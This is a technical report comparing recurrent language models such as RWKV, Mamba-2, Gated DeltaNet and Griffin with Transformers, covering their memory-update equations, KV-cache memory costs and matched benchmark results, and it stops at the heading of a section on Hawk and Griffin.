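# Recurrent language models such as RWKV and Griffin: do they keep pace with Transformers at scale?

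## Recurrent language models and how they are compared with Transformers

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stores information about what it has read in a memory of fixed size. The Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. RWKV, Griffin and related models use a form of recurrence that trains efficiently on modern chips, and in small experiments they often match Transformers. This report examines whether they still do so with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. At 8 billion parameters, recurrent models with no attention can match Transformers on training loss and many standard benchmarks, but they are much less reliable at recall from the prompt (reproducing a fact from earlier in the input).

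In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, ranging from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. At the largest size, every attention-free model averaged higher than the plain Transformer on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense. But they were worse at retrieving facts from the text they were given. Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text and asked the models for one of them. The best attention-free model with 8 billion parameters gave the right year 68.2% of the time, while both Transformer variants of that size scored above 97%.

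### Attention and the KV cache

Transformers and recurrent models both assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Validation loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured on text outside the training set. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%.

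A good prediction often depends on something many tokens back. Attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the Transformer, handles this by direct lookup. Each attention layer turns every token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

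$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. A layer runs many of these lookups, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can process all positions of a Transformer's input at once, but the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the text's length. During generation, tokens arrive one by one, and the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. Each new token adds a key and a value for each head in each attention layer. *Griffin* (De, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the model of that name, gives the cache's growth as a reason why Transformers generate slowly on long sequences.

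### The recurrent state

Recurrent networks are older than Transformers. Vaswani and colleagues abandoned them because classical recurrent networks have to process text one step at a time during training. Each hidden state is a nonlinear function of the one before, so training can't make full use of parallel hardware. The newer models avoid this with a linear recurrence, a memory update that is linear in the previous memory.

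Attention itself leads to such an update after one simplification. Drop the exponential and the normalising sum, and the output becomes

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t$$

The bracket on the right no longer contains the query. The model can therefore build it up while reading and throw away the individual keys and values. The bracket is a matrix, $S_t$, whose size depends on the lengths of the key and value vectors and has nothing to do with the length of the text. This matrix is the recurrent state. Most of the models discussed here update and read it in the same general way:

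$$S_t = S_{t-1} A_t + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ controls what happens to the old contents, and the number $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new pair goes in. Suppose the state holds a single value $v$ under a key $k$ of length one. A query equal to $k$ returns $v$ exactly, one orthogonal to $k$ returns zero, and one that partly overlaps with $k$ returns a fraction of $v$. When the matrix holds many pairs, the fractions returned from the other pairs add up to noise.

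Plain linear attention, in which $A_t$ is the identity and nothing ever fades, does much worse than a Transformer at language modelling. Later designs mostly differ in how they treat the old contents. Gated linear attention, from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, multiplies the memory by a decay before each write:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

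The decay $\alpha_t$ is a vector computed from the current token, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the key, so some parts of the memory can fade quickly while others last.

Mamba-2, from Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, comes out of a separate line of work on state-space models, but its update has nearly the same form. It uses one decay for the whole matrix:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

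A single number is a cruder control than a vector, so Dao and Gu's model is slightly less expressive, but it is faster because the simpler update runs on the matrix-multiplication units of modern chips. Their implementation is 2 to 8 times faster than that of the original Mamba and allows a state at least 8 times as large with little slowdown.

Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combines the decay with the delta rule. It first reads what the memory currently returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

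$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Multiplying this out gives the general form again, with $A_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$.

The difference matters when a text revises an earlier statement. Suppose a document gives a door code and later replaces it, and both statements produce the same key $k$, with values $v_1$ and then $v_2$. Under Mamba-2 with a decay of 0.9, a query for $k$ just after the second statement returns $0.9\,v_1 + v_2$, a blend of the two codes. Under Gated DeltaNet with $\beta_t = 1$, it returns $v_2$ alone. Mamba-2 could remove $v_1$ only by decaying everything else in the memory at the same rate. The delta rule without decay edits one association at a time, so it cannot clear the memory quickly when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues therefore combined decay with the delta rule in Gated DeltaNet. Its 2026 successor,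 *Gated DeltaNet-2*, still groups Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 as models that add to a decayed state, and the DeltaNet family as models that write a correction.

The delta rule's practical contribution is less clear. Allen-Zhu compared gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet with the same parameter budget and memory size, and Gated DeltaNet scored higher on standard benchmarks at every model size. After Allen-Zhu added small layers that mix each token with the three before it, the scores differed by at most 0.3 points in either direction, and the training-loss curves nearly coincided. On this evidence, much of the delta rule's benefit on standard benchmarks may come from easier access to the last few tokens, which a far simpler component can provide.

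RWKV-6 follows the gated-linear-attention formula but computes the decay in its own way. Griffin's recurrent layers store their state as a vector instead of a matrix and update each entry separately.

All these updates allow parallel training because the decay and write strength depend on the current token and never on the memory itself. The state at any point is therefore a weighted sum of earlier contributions, whose terms can be grouped in any way. Implementations split the text into chunks, compare all pairs of tokens within each chunk using matrix multiplications, much as attention does, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. For a fixed chunk size, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Gated DeltaNet needs extra algebra because its $A_t$ matrices are not diagonal, but the same method works because its correction term is still linear in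 $S_{t-1}$.

### One layer at 32,000 tokens

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compare the memory that different layers need during generation. Their starting point is Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. With full multi-head attention, a layer has 32 heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number and 32,768 tokens, the cache for one layer is

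2 (key and value) × 32,768 tokens × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 536,870,912 bytes = 512 MiB.

The Gated DeltaNet layer in their own model has 30 heads, each with a state matrix of 192 by 96 numbers:

30 heads × 192 × 96 numbers × 2 bytes = 1,105,920 bytes ≈ 1.05 MiB.

The attention layer needs about 485 times as much memory. The ratio depends on length, since the cache grows by 16 KiB per token and the recurrent state stays the same size. The two are equal at about 68 tokens, and the cache is smaller below that. At a million tokens, the cache would take roughly 15,600 MiB and the recurrent state still 1.05 MiB.

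Full multi-head attention is also the version of attention that uses the most memory. Many Transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 such sets instead of 32, the cache falls to 128 MiB, or 121 times the recurrent state. If the layer also attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, the cache stops growing at 16 MiB, about 15 times the recurrent state. A recurrent layer therefore still uses less memory than these attention layers, but the ratio is much smaller than with full multi-head attention.

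### Attention-free models and hybrids

Many models described as recurrent contain some attention, and the amount determines what their results can show. Attention-free models, such as RWKV, Hawk (from the same paper as Griffin) and pure Mamba-2, must carry all information about earlier text in a fixed-size state. Only these models can test whether recurrence can replace attention entirely.

Griffin is a hybrid model that repeats two recurrent blocks followed by one local attention block. The attention covers a fixed window, 1,024 tokens by default, so the model's total memory is bounded, as in an attention-free model. Griffin can directly look up the key and value of any token within the window, but for older tokens it relies on what its layers have carried forward. De and colleagues describe local attention as modelling the recent past, while the recurrent layers carry information over long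 distances.

Other hybrids keep a few layers of global attention, which can access the whole text. Olmo Hybrid has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. NVIDIA's Mamba-2-Hybrid has 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Large open models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear also mix attention and recurrent layers. These models still have a growing KV cache, but in fewer layers. Using the figures above, one full-attention layer and three Gated DeltaNet layers need about 515 MiB at 32,768 tokens, nearly all of it for the attention layer's cache, while four full-attention layers need 2,048 MiB. If such a model recalls a fact from 30,000 tokens back, the attention layers may have retrieved it, so the result is weak evidence of what recurrent layers can do alone.

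### What "scale" means

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) describe scale by the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, and the amount of computation *C*. They estimate that a Transformer needs about 6 operations per parameter per training token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. The estimate leaves out the part of attention's computation that depends on text length, but it is good enough to compare experiments. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, which cost Allen-Zhu roughly $100,000 per run. The same three quantities appear in the scaling laws that predict a model's loss from its size and data.

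"At scale" can thus mean a large model, a long training run or both, and published comparisons differ widely in model size and training length. NVIDIA's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison at 8 billion parameters. It compares a Transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The table gives the largest size at which each study compared recurrent models with its own Transformer. The last column applies the 6*ND* rule to rounded figures.

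| Study | Recurrent models | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | Gated linear attention (attention-free) | 1.3 billion | 0.1 trillion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| De and colleagues | Hawk (attention-free), Griffin (local attention) | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Allen-Zhu | Mamba-2, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet (attention-free) | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
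| Waleffe and colleagues | Mamba-2 (attention-free), Mamba-2-Hybrid (global attention) | 8 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Merrill and colleagues | Olmo Hybrid (global attention) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The largest value is more than 300 times the smallest. The evidence in these studies covers training on up to 3.5 trillion tokens for attention-free models and up to 0.3 trillion for Griffin's local-attention design.

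### Matched comparisons

Models on a leaderboard differ in much more than architecture. Waleffe and colleagues point out that the training data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the evaluation procedure usually differ too. Any of these can affect scores more than architecture does. Allen-Zhu cites NVIDIA's finding that, at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, switching between well-known web datasets changed the average score on ten benchmarks by 3 to 7 points. In Allen-Zhu's own runs at that size, scores differed by around 1 point between architectures. Tuning also matters, because Allen-Zhu's plain Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than NVIDIA's with the same data, size and token count.

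A matched comparison rules out most other explanations for a difference in scores by training each architecture on the same data, for the same number of tokens, at nearly the same size, and running the same tests on all of them. In the Griffin paper, De and colleagues trained a Griffin model with 7 billion parameters and a Transformer with 6 billion on the same 300 billion tokens. Griffin averaged 65.8 on six benchmarks and the Transformer averaged 64.2. Meta's Llama-2, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, averaged 65.3 after 2 trillion tokens. Since De and colleagues' Transformer came within about a point of Llama-2 with nearly seven times less data, most of Griffin's apparent data efficiency relative to Llama-2 must come from the data, the tuning or the scoring. Griffin's architecture accounts for at most the 1.6-point difference between the two matched models, and some of that may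 be due to Griffin's extra parameters.

Studies differ in how closely they match the models they compare. Waleffe and colleagues used identical training settings for every architecture, after smaller trials suggested that Mamba and the Transformer work best with similar settings. Allen-Zhu instead tried two or three learning rates (the step size in training) for every model, to avoid using a setting that happened to favor one architecture. Allen-Zhu also gave all the attention-free models recurrent states of equal size, because the state sizes of the standard versions differ by a factor of two. This required rebuilding Mamba-2 with half its usual depth and added feed-forward layers, so the results may not carry over to the standard version. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid, at 7.0 billion parameters, with the existing Olmo 3, at 6.8 billion, and made a few small changes to the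 training settings. They call the comparison largely clean, and supported it with smaller experiments under fully matched conditions.

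## RWKV: how it works and how it scores up to 14 billion parameters

RWKV is a family of attention-free language models based on an idea by the developer Bo Peng. The name stands for receptance, weight, key and value, the quantities each layer works with. In *RWKV*, Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) trained the fourth version, RWKV-4, at six sizes from 169 million to 14 billion parameters and reported that it performed on par with Transformers of similar size. Versions 5, 6 and 7 kept the layer's basic structure but gave it a larger and more selective memory. RWKV models have mostly matched Transformers on short questions about common sense and everyday science. They have done worse on questions whose answers depend on details of a passage, and the earlier models did much worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

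### One RWKV-4 layer, step by step

Each RWKV layer has two parts. Time mixing replaces attention and brings in information from earlier tokens, while channel mixing replaces the Transformer's feed-forward layer. The input at position $t$ is a vector $x_t$, whose entries are called channels. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 channels and 40 layers.

Time mixing starts with a token shift, which blends each token's vector with the one before it:

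$$r_t = W_r\,(\mu_r \odot x_t + (1-\mu_r) \odot x_{t-1})$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mu_r$ holds a learned mixing proportion for each channel. If a channel has the value 4 at the current token and 0 at the previous one, a proportion of 0.75 gives 3. The key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$ come from the same formula, each with its own proportions and matrix. The formula gives RWKV built-in access to the previous token, similar to the access that Allen-Zhu gave other recurrent models by adding small mixing layers.

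The value is the content to remember, and the key sets how heavily that content counts. Each channel then computes a weighted average of all its values so far:

$$wkv_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} c_{t,i}\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} c_{t,i}}, \qquad c_{t,i} = e^{k_i}\,(e^{-w})^{\,t-1-i} \ \text{ for } i < t, \qquad c_{t,t} = e^{k_t}\, e^{u}$$

The decay $w$ is a learned vector with no negative entries. Each further token multiplies an earlier token's weight by $e^{-w}$. The current token gets a learned bonus, $u$, instead of the decay.

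During generation the model doesn't need the whole sum. It keeps two running totals per channel, one for the numerator and one for the denominator:

$$a_t = e^{-w} a_{t-1} + e^{k_t} v_t, \qquad b_t = e^{-w} b_{t-1} + e^{k_t}$$

$$wkv_t = \frac{a_{t-1} + c_{t,t}\, v_t}{b_{t-1} + c_{t,t}}$$

For example, a single channel might have a decay factor $e^{-w}$ of 0.5 and a bonus factor $e^{u}$ of 2, and receive three tokens, the first with a strong key.

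| Token | $e^{k}$ | $v$ | Output $wkv$ | $a$ afterwards | $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 80 / 8 = 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (40 + 4) / (4 + 2) ≈ 7.33 | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | (22 + 8) / (3 + 2) = 6 | 15 | 2.5 |

In the third output, the three tokens have weights of 2, 1 and 2. The first token's weight started at 4 and has halved.

The receptance comes in last, as a gate:

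$$o_t = W_o\,(\sigma(r_t) \odot wkv_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each entry of $r_t$ into a number between 0 and 1. If the receptance in the example is 0 at the third token, the gate is 0.5, and the channel passes on 3 instead of 6. The matrix $W_o$ then mixes the channels.

Channel mixing has no running totals. It applies another token shift to get a new receptance $r'_t$ and key $k'_t$, sets the negative entries of the key to zero, squares the rest and gates the result:

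$$o'_t = \sigma(r'_t) \odot \left(W'_v \max(k'_t, 0)^2\right)$$

In RWKV-4, the third token in the example cannot change the balance between the first two. The keys and the decay have already fixed it, and the receptance only lets more or less of the average through. In attention, the third token's query would be scored against each earlier key, so token 2 could get nearly all the weight and token 1 almost none. An RWKV-4 layer can still store different information in different channels, which decay at different rates. With a decay factor of 0.99, a token's weight halves in about 69 tokens, and with 0.999 in about 693. When Peng and colleagues plotted the factors in their smallest model, many in the first layer were close to 0, so those channels retain little beyond the nearest tokens. Several in the last layers were at or very near 1.

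### Eagle and Finch: a matrix for a memory

Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, replaced the running totals with a matrix for each head. In the notation of the previous section, Eagle (RWKV-5) computes

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(w) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = \left(S_{t-1} + v_t (u \odot k_t)^\top\right) r_t$$

The decay $w$ is again a learned vector, now written directly as factors between 0 and 1, and $u$ still gives the current token its own weight. Eagle drops the denominator and the exponentials around the keys. It normalises each head's result $y_t$ and multiplies it by another gate.

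The receptance now multiplies the matrix, so it acts as a query and can retrieve what the model stored under a particular key, which wasn't possible in RWKV-4. Token shift also becomes more useful. In "Ada Lovelace", the key at "Lovelace" can carry information about "Ada" while the value carries "Lovelace". When "Ada" appears again, its receptance can retrieve "Lovelace". Peng and colleagues point out that a single layer can learn this kind of copying.

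The memory is also larger. A layer with 4,096 channels, in heads of 64 channels each, stores 64 matrices of 64 by 64, or 262,144 numbers. These are the sizes that Peng and colleagues used in their speed tests. That is 32 times as many numbers as in the two running totals of an RWKV-4 layer of the same width, which hold 8,192.

Finch (RWKV-6) makes the decay depend on the text, as gated linear attention does. Eagle's factors are the same at every token, so a channel that fades quickly does so even when the next words are filler. Finch computes a new vector $w_t$ at each token:

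$$w_t = \exp(-\exp(d_t)), \qquad d_t = \lambda + \tanh(z_t A)\,B$$

Here $z_t$ is a blend of the current and previous tokens, $\lambda$ is a learned starting point, and $A$ and $B$ are two narrow matrices that adjust $\lambda$ with little computation. The double exponential keeps every factor between 0 and 1. Finch also computes the token-shift proportions from the text instead of fixing them after training.

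### Goose: the generalised delta rule

Finch can fade a whole key channel but can't correct one stored association. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, added that with a more flexible version of the delta rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\mathrm{Diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t\,(a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^\top\right) + v_t \tilde{k}_t^\top$$

The model reads what the memory holds under a removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ of length one, subtracts some of it, and writes the new value under a second key, $\tilde{k}_t$. The vector $a_t$ (unrelated to the running total in RWKV-4) sets how much to remove in each channel. Gated DeltaNet is the special case in which a single number $\alpha$ replaces $w_t$, every entry of $a_t$ equals $\alpha\beta$, and the write key is $\beta$ times the removal key.

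Suppose the memory holds a value $v$ under the key (0.6, 0.8), and nothing decays. With $a_t$ = (1, 1), the update erases the value completely. With $a_t$ = (1, 0), it clears only the first channel, and a query for the same key still returns 0.64 $v$. Gated DeltaNet has to remove the same share from both channels. Peng, Zhang and colleagues also showed that the new rule can track changing states, such as the position of pieces after a series of swaps, as Transformers probably can't.

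### RWKV-4 against Transformers in 2023

Peng and colleagues trained every RWKV-4 model on one pass through the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text totaling 330 billion tokens. They compared the models with the open Transformer families Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. Pythia is the most informative comparison because EleutherAI trained it on the same dataset, for about the same number of tokens and at similar sizes.

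The table gives RWKV-4's score minus Pythia's, in percentage points, on seven tests of common sense and school science. No Pythia model has 14 billion parameters, so the last column uses an estimate that Peng and colleagues interpolated from a smaller and a larger Transformer.

| Test | 0.17B | 0.43B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
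| StoryCloze | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| HellaSwag | +0.6 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Easy | +2.4 | +2.5 | +2.7 | +2.4 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| OpenBookQA | +0.4 | +2.4 | +3.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| WinoGrande | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Average | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

RWKV-4 is ahead by around a point on average, and its lead shows no steady trend over an 80-fold range of model sizes. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be noise. RWKV-4 does not lead on WinoGrande, where the model has to compare details within a sentence to work out which of two people or things it refers to.

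RWKV-4 was clearly behind Pythia on two tests that require reading a passage. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a short passage, chosen so that the final sentence alone isn't enough. The three smallest RWKV-4 models trailed by 6.0, 5.3 and 4.0 points, in order of size. The gap had closed at 3 billion parameters, where RWKV-4 scored 64.0% in the 2023 paper and Pythia scored 63.8% in tests that Peng and colleagues published a year later. The largest RWKV-4 model scored 71.1%, according to the model card for BlinkDL's *RWKV-4 14B*. On ReCoRD, where the model must fill in a blank using a news article, the three smallest models trailed by 4.3, 4.6 and 4.5 points, so the gap didn't narrow over that range.

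Pythia and RWKV-4 still differ in more than architecture. *Mamba* (2023) notes that Pythia was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and RWKV-4 on sequences of 1,024. Its table of scores also shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of tests and rival models. RWKV-4 with 3 billion parameters averages 59.6 on six tests, while OPT with 2.7 billion, which was trained on a different dataset from RWKV-4, averages 58.7. The lead depends on ARC-Easy, where RWKV-4 scores 67.8 and OPT scores 60.8. OPT is ahead on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande.

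The evidence from 2023 supports a fairly narrow claim of parity. When trained on the same data for 330 billion tokens, RWKV-4 did as well as a Transformer on short questions at every size. Later models were trained on many times more data, and the twelve tests in the paper's headline comparison did not include MMLU.

### The warnings about recall, and the order of the prompt

Peng and colleagues expected RWKV to have trouble recalling small details from very long texts, because everything it has read must pass through a single vector over many steps. They also expected the wording of the prompt to matter more than it does for a Transformer, since RWKV carries only part of the prompt forward.

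The researchers tested the effect of prompt order on a chat version of the 14-billion-parameter RWKV model. The main task, RTE, gives a premise and a hypothesis and asks whether the first implies the second. The original prompt, chosen to suit ChatGPT, put the premise and hypothesis before the instructions for answering. The rewritten prompt asked the question first and then gave the two sentences. With this change, RWKV's macro F1, which averages performance over the possible answers, rose from 44.2 to 74.8. ChatGPT scored 88.1 with the original prompt.

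A recurrent model has to select what to store as it reads. Putting the question before the two sentences lets the model select details relevant to it. If the question comes last, the model may already have lost the detail it needs, while a Transformer can still access every word.

The experiment is weaker support for this explanation than the jump suggests. The rewrite changed the wording along with the order, and dropped the instruction to reply with one of two exact labels. A score of 44.2 is below the 50 or so that random answers would earn on a balanced two-way task, so the first prompt may simply have confused the model about the form of the answer. The researchers did not report how ChatGPT did with the new order. And the other three tasks hardly moved:

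| Task | GPT-style prompt | Adapted prompt | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 44.2 | 74.8 | 88.1 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 47.9 | 49.3 | 81.7 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in comments) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 25.6 |
| PolEmo2 (sentiment in Polish reviews) | 38.2 | 40.9 | 44.1 |

Peng and colleagues concluded that better prompts may narrow the gap but can't replace free access to the whole text. They also found that asking the model to reason step by step on mathematics questions cut its accuracy from 80.7% to 48.1%. They suggested that the extra text pushes useful information out of the model's memory, though a model of that generation may also just have reasoned badly.

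The first warning also applied to later versions. Finch reached very high accuracy on a small artificial recall task, beating the other well-known non-Transformer designs that Peng and colleagues tried. Full-sized language models did less well. In tests published by the RWKV project, a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-6 found a single planted fact almost as reliably as Llama-2, but on one of the harder versions of the test, with many competing facts, it scored 7.7% compared with Llama-2's 84.4%.

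### Eagle against Llama-2 and Mistral

Eagle was the first RWKV model to train on more than a trillion tokens. Peng and colleagues built a dataset of 1.12 trillion tokens, about 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code, and trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on it. They compared the largest with well-known Transformers on nine English benchmarks. The table adds an average that excludes GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

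| Model | Training tokens | Average of nine | Without GLUE | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.33 trillion | 63.8 | 65.9 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 32.0 |
| Eagle 7B | 1.1 trillion | 71.5 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 39.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 71.1 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | undisclosed | 75.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 50.1 |

Eagle is slightly ahead of Llama-2 on the published average. The lead comes entirely from GLUE, where Eagle scores 57.5 and Llama-2 scores 42.9. Without GLUE, Llama-2 leads by 1.3 points. The GLUE scores are a doubtful measure of ability, since Llama-2 also scores below the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and the 3-billion-parameter Eagle scores below the Eagle model half its size.

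Eagle and Llama-2 are within about two points of each other on LAMBADA, PIQA, WinoGrande, SciQ and COPA. Llama-2 leads by 2.6 points on ARC-Easy, 3.6 on ARC-Challenge and 5.1 on HellaSwag. Eagle therefore lacks the weakness on LAMBADA that the smallest RWKV-4 models showed, and it trails on tests where RWKV-4 had matched or beaten Pythia. A defect in the recurrent design seems an unlikely explanation for that pattern. Eagle was trained on roughly 0.8 trillion tokens of English, well under half of Llama-2's total, and that difference may be enough to explain the deficits.

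The same caution applies to Eagle's wins. It averages 58.2 on a set of multilingual benchmarks, against 54.3 for Llama-2 and 55.5 for Mistral, but Peng and colleagues designed its dataset and tokenizer for languages other than English. Eagle also leads Pythia by nearly 8 points, but it was trained on more than three times as much text. When RWKV-4 and Pythia were trained on the same data, RWKV-4 led by about 1 point.

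Eagle did worse on tasks with longer documents. On Bamboo, a set of tests with inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, a chat-tuned Eagle averaged 16.8%, compared with 24.1% for Llama-2's chat version and 39.3% for Mistral's. The three models had different chat training, which strongly affects such scores.

### MMLU

Eagle comes close to Llama-2 on common sense, but its largest deficit was on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that isn't among the nine benchmarks. It scored 30.9%, compared with about 45% for Llama-2 at the same size and 25% for guessing.

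Later RWKV models did far better. The RWKV-7 figures below come from the RWKV project's evaluation page, and the older figures may come from a somewhat different test procedure.

| Model | How the developers made it | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle 7B (RWKV-5) | Trained on 1.1 trillion tokens | 30.9% |
| Finch 7B (RWKV-6) | Further training of Eagle 7B | 41.7% |
| Finch 14B (RWKV-6) | Two stacked copies of the 7B model, trained further | 56.1% |
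| RWKV-7 1.5B | Training history partly documented | 50.5% |
| RWKV-7 2.9B | Training history partly documented | 61.3% |
| RWKV-7 7.2B | Training history partly documented | 65.1% |
| RWKV-7 13.3B | Training history partly documented | 76.5% |

Finch 14B scored 25 points higher than Eagle 7B on MMLU, but less than 5 points higher on HellaSwag and less than 7 points higher on ARC. The RWKV project made both Finch models by continuing to train Eagle's weights on the same dataset, so the gains combine the effects of the new decay, the extra training and, for the larger model, twice as many layers.

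RWKV-7 with 1.5 billion parameters then beat Finch with 7 billion on MMLU. Because MMLU tests stored knowledge, no plausible change to the memory update would make up for such a difference in size, so the training data must have improved a great deal as well. MMLU scores depend strongly on the choice of training text, which makes the low scores of Eagle and Finch poor evidence that attention-free models can't do well on the test. RWKV-7's high scores are also poor evidence that such models match Transformers, both for this reason and because the project lists no Transformer scores for comparison.

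### RWKV-7 against newer Transformers

Peng, Zhang and colleagues assembled a larger dataset of 3.1 trillion tokens for RWKV-7. They built some of their main models by upgrading existing RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 models to the new design and training them further. According to the abstract of *RWKV-7 "Goose"*, the 2.9-billion-parameter model matched the best models of its size on English benchmarks and beat them on multilingual ones, despite being trained on "dramatically fewer tokens" than other top models.

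The project has since released larger models. Its evaluation page includes one with 13.3 billion parameters, and in August 2026 the project published a new version with 7.2 billion that still uses no attention. RWKV-4 14B remains the largest RWKV model with a clearly documented training run from scratch. Developers have also made RWKV models by converting trained Transformers, but those keep much of what the Transformer learned.

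To compare its models directly with recent Transformers, the RWKV project uses Uncheatable Eval, which measures how well a model compresses newly published text that it is unlikely to have seen in training. A model that predicts the next token well can compress text into less space, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Parameters | Average | Fan fiction | Wikipedia | C++ code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
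| RWKV-7 | 13.3B | 6.843 | 9.848 | 7.636 | 4.026 |
| Qwen3 | 14.8B | 6.845 | 10.569 | 7.942 | 3.439 |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2B | 6.945 | 10.540 | 7.607 | 3.883 |
| RWKV-7 | 7.2B | 7.222 | 10.164 | 7.996 | 4.378 |
| Qwen3 | 8.2B | 7.091 | 10.890 | 8.255 | 3.617 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0B | 7.162 | 10.619 | 7.785 | 4.174 |

At the largest size, RWKV-7 and Qwen3 are practically tied. At the middle size, RWKV-7 is about 2% behind Qwen3 and 1% behind Llama 3, with about 10% fewer parameters. These results show no sign that the recurrent models fall further behind as they grow.

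The two largest models tie on average because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. RWKV-7 is 7% better than Qwen3 on fan fiction and 17% worse on C++ code. Much of the difference on code probably comes from how much code each developer put into the training data, since Gemma 3, a Transformer, is also 13% worse than Qwen3 on the same code. RWKV-7's fixed-size memory might also contribute, because code contains long-range references to exact names, which such a memory might handle badly.

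### Why the data gets in the way

The same page lists two RWKV-7 models with the same architecture and an identical 2.948 billion parameters. The one from February 2025 scores 7.800, and the one from November 2025 scores 7.486, where lower is better. Llama 3.2, a Transformer with 3.2 billion parameters, scores 7.643, almost exactly halfway between them, so it beats the February model but not the November one. Nine months of changes to the data and training moved RWKV-7's score by about twice the gap between either model and Llama.

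Without a matched comparison, readers would at least need to know what each model was trained on, and the RWKV page gives no token counts for any model. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which grades how open AI models are, found that the model card for the newer RWKV-7 series names some datasets without detailing how the developers used them. Token counts alone wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison, because a developer who selects better text can match a rival with fewer tokens, whatever the architecture. The small training budget of RWKV-7 therefore doesn't show that recurrent models learn faster.

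Of all these results, only the RWKV-4 and Pythia series come close to a matched comparison, and both stop at 330 billion tokens.

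## Hawk, Griffin and RecurrentGemma: how they work and how they score

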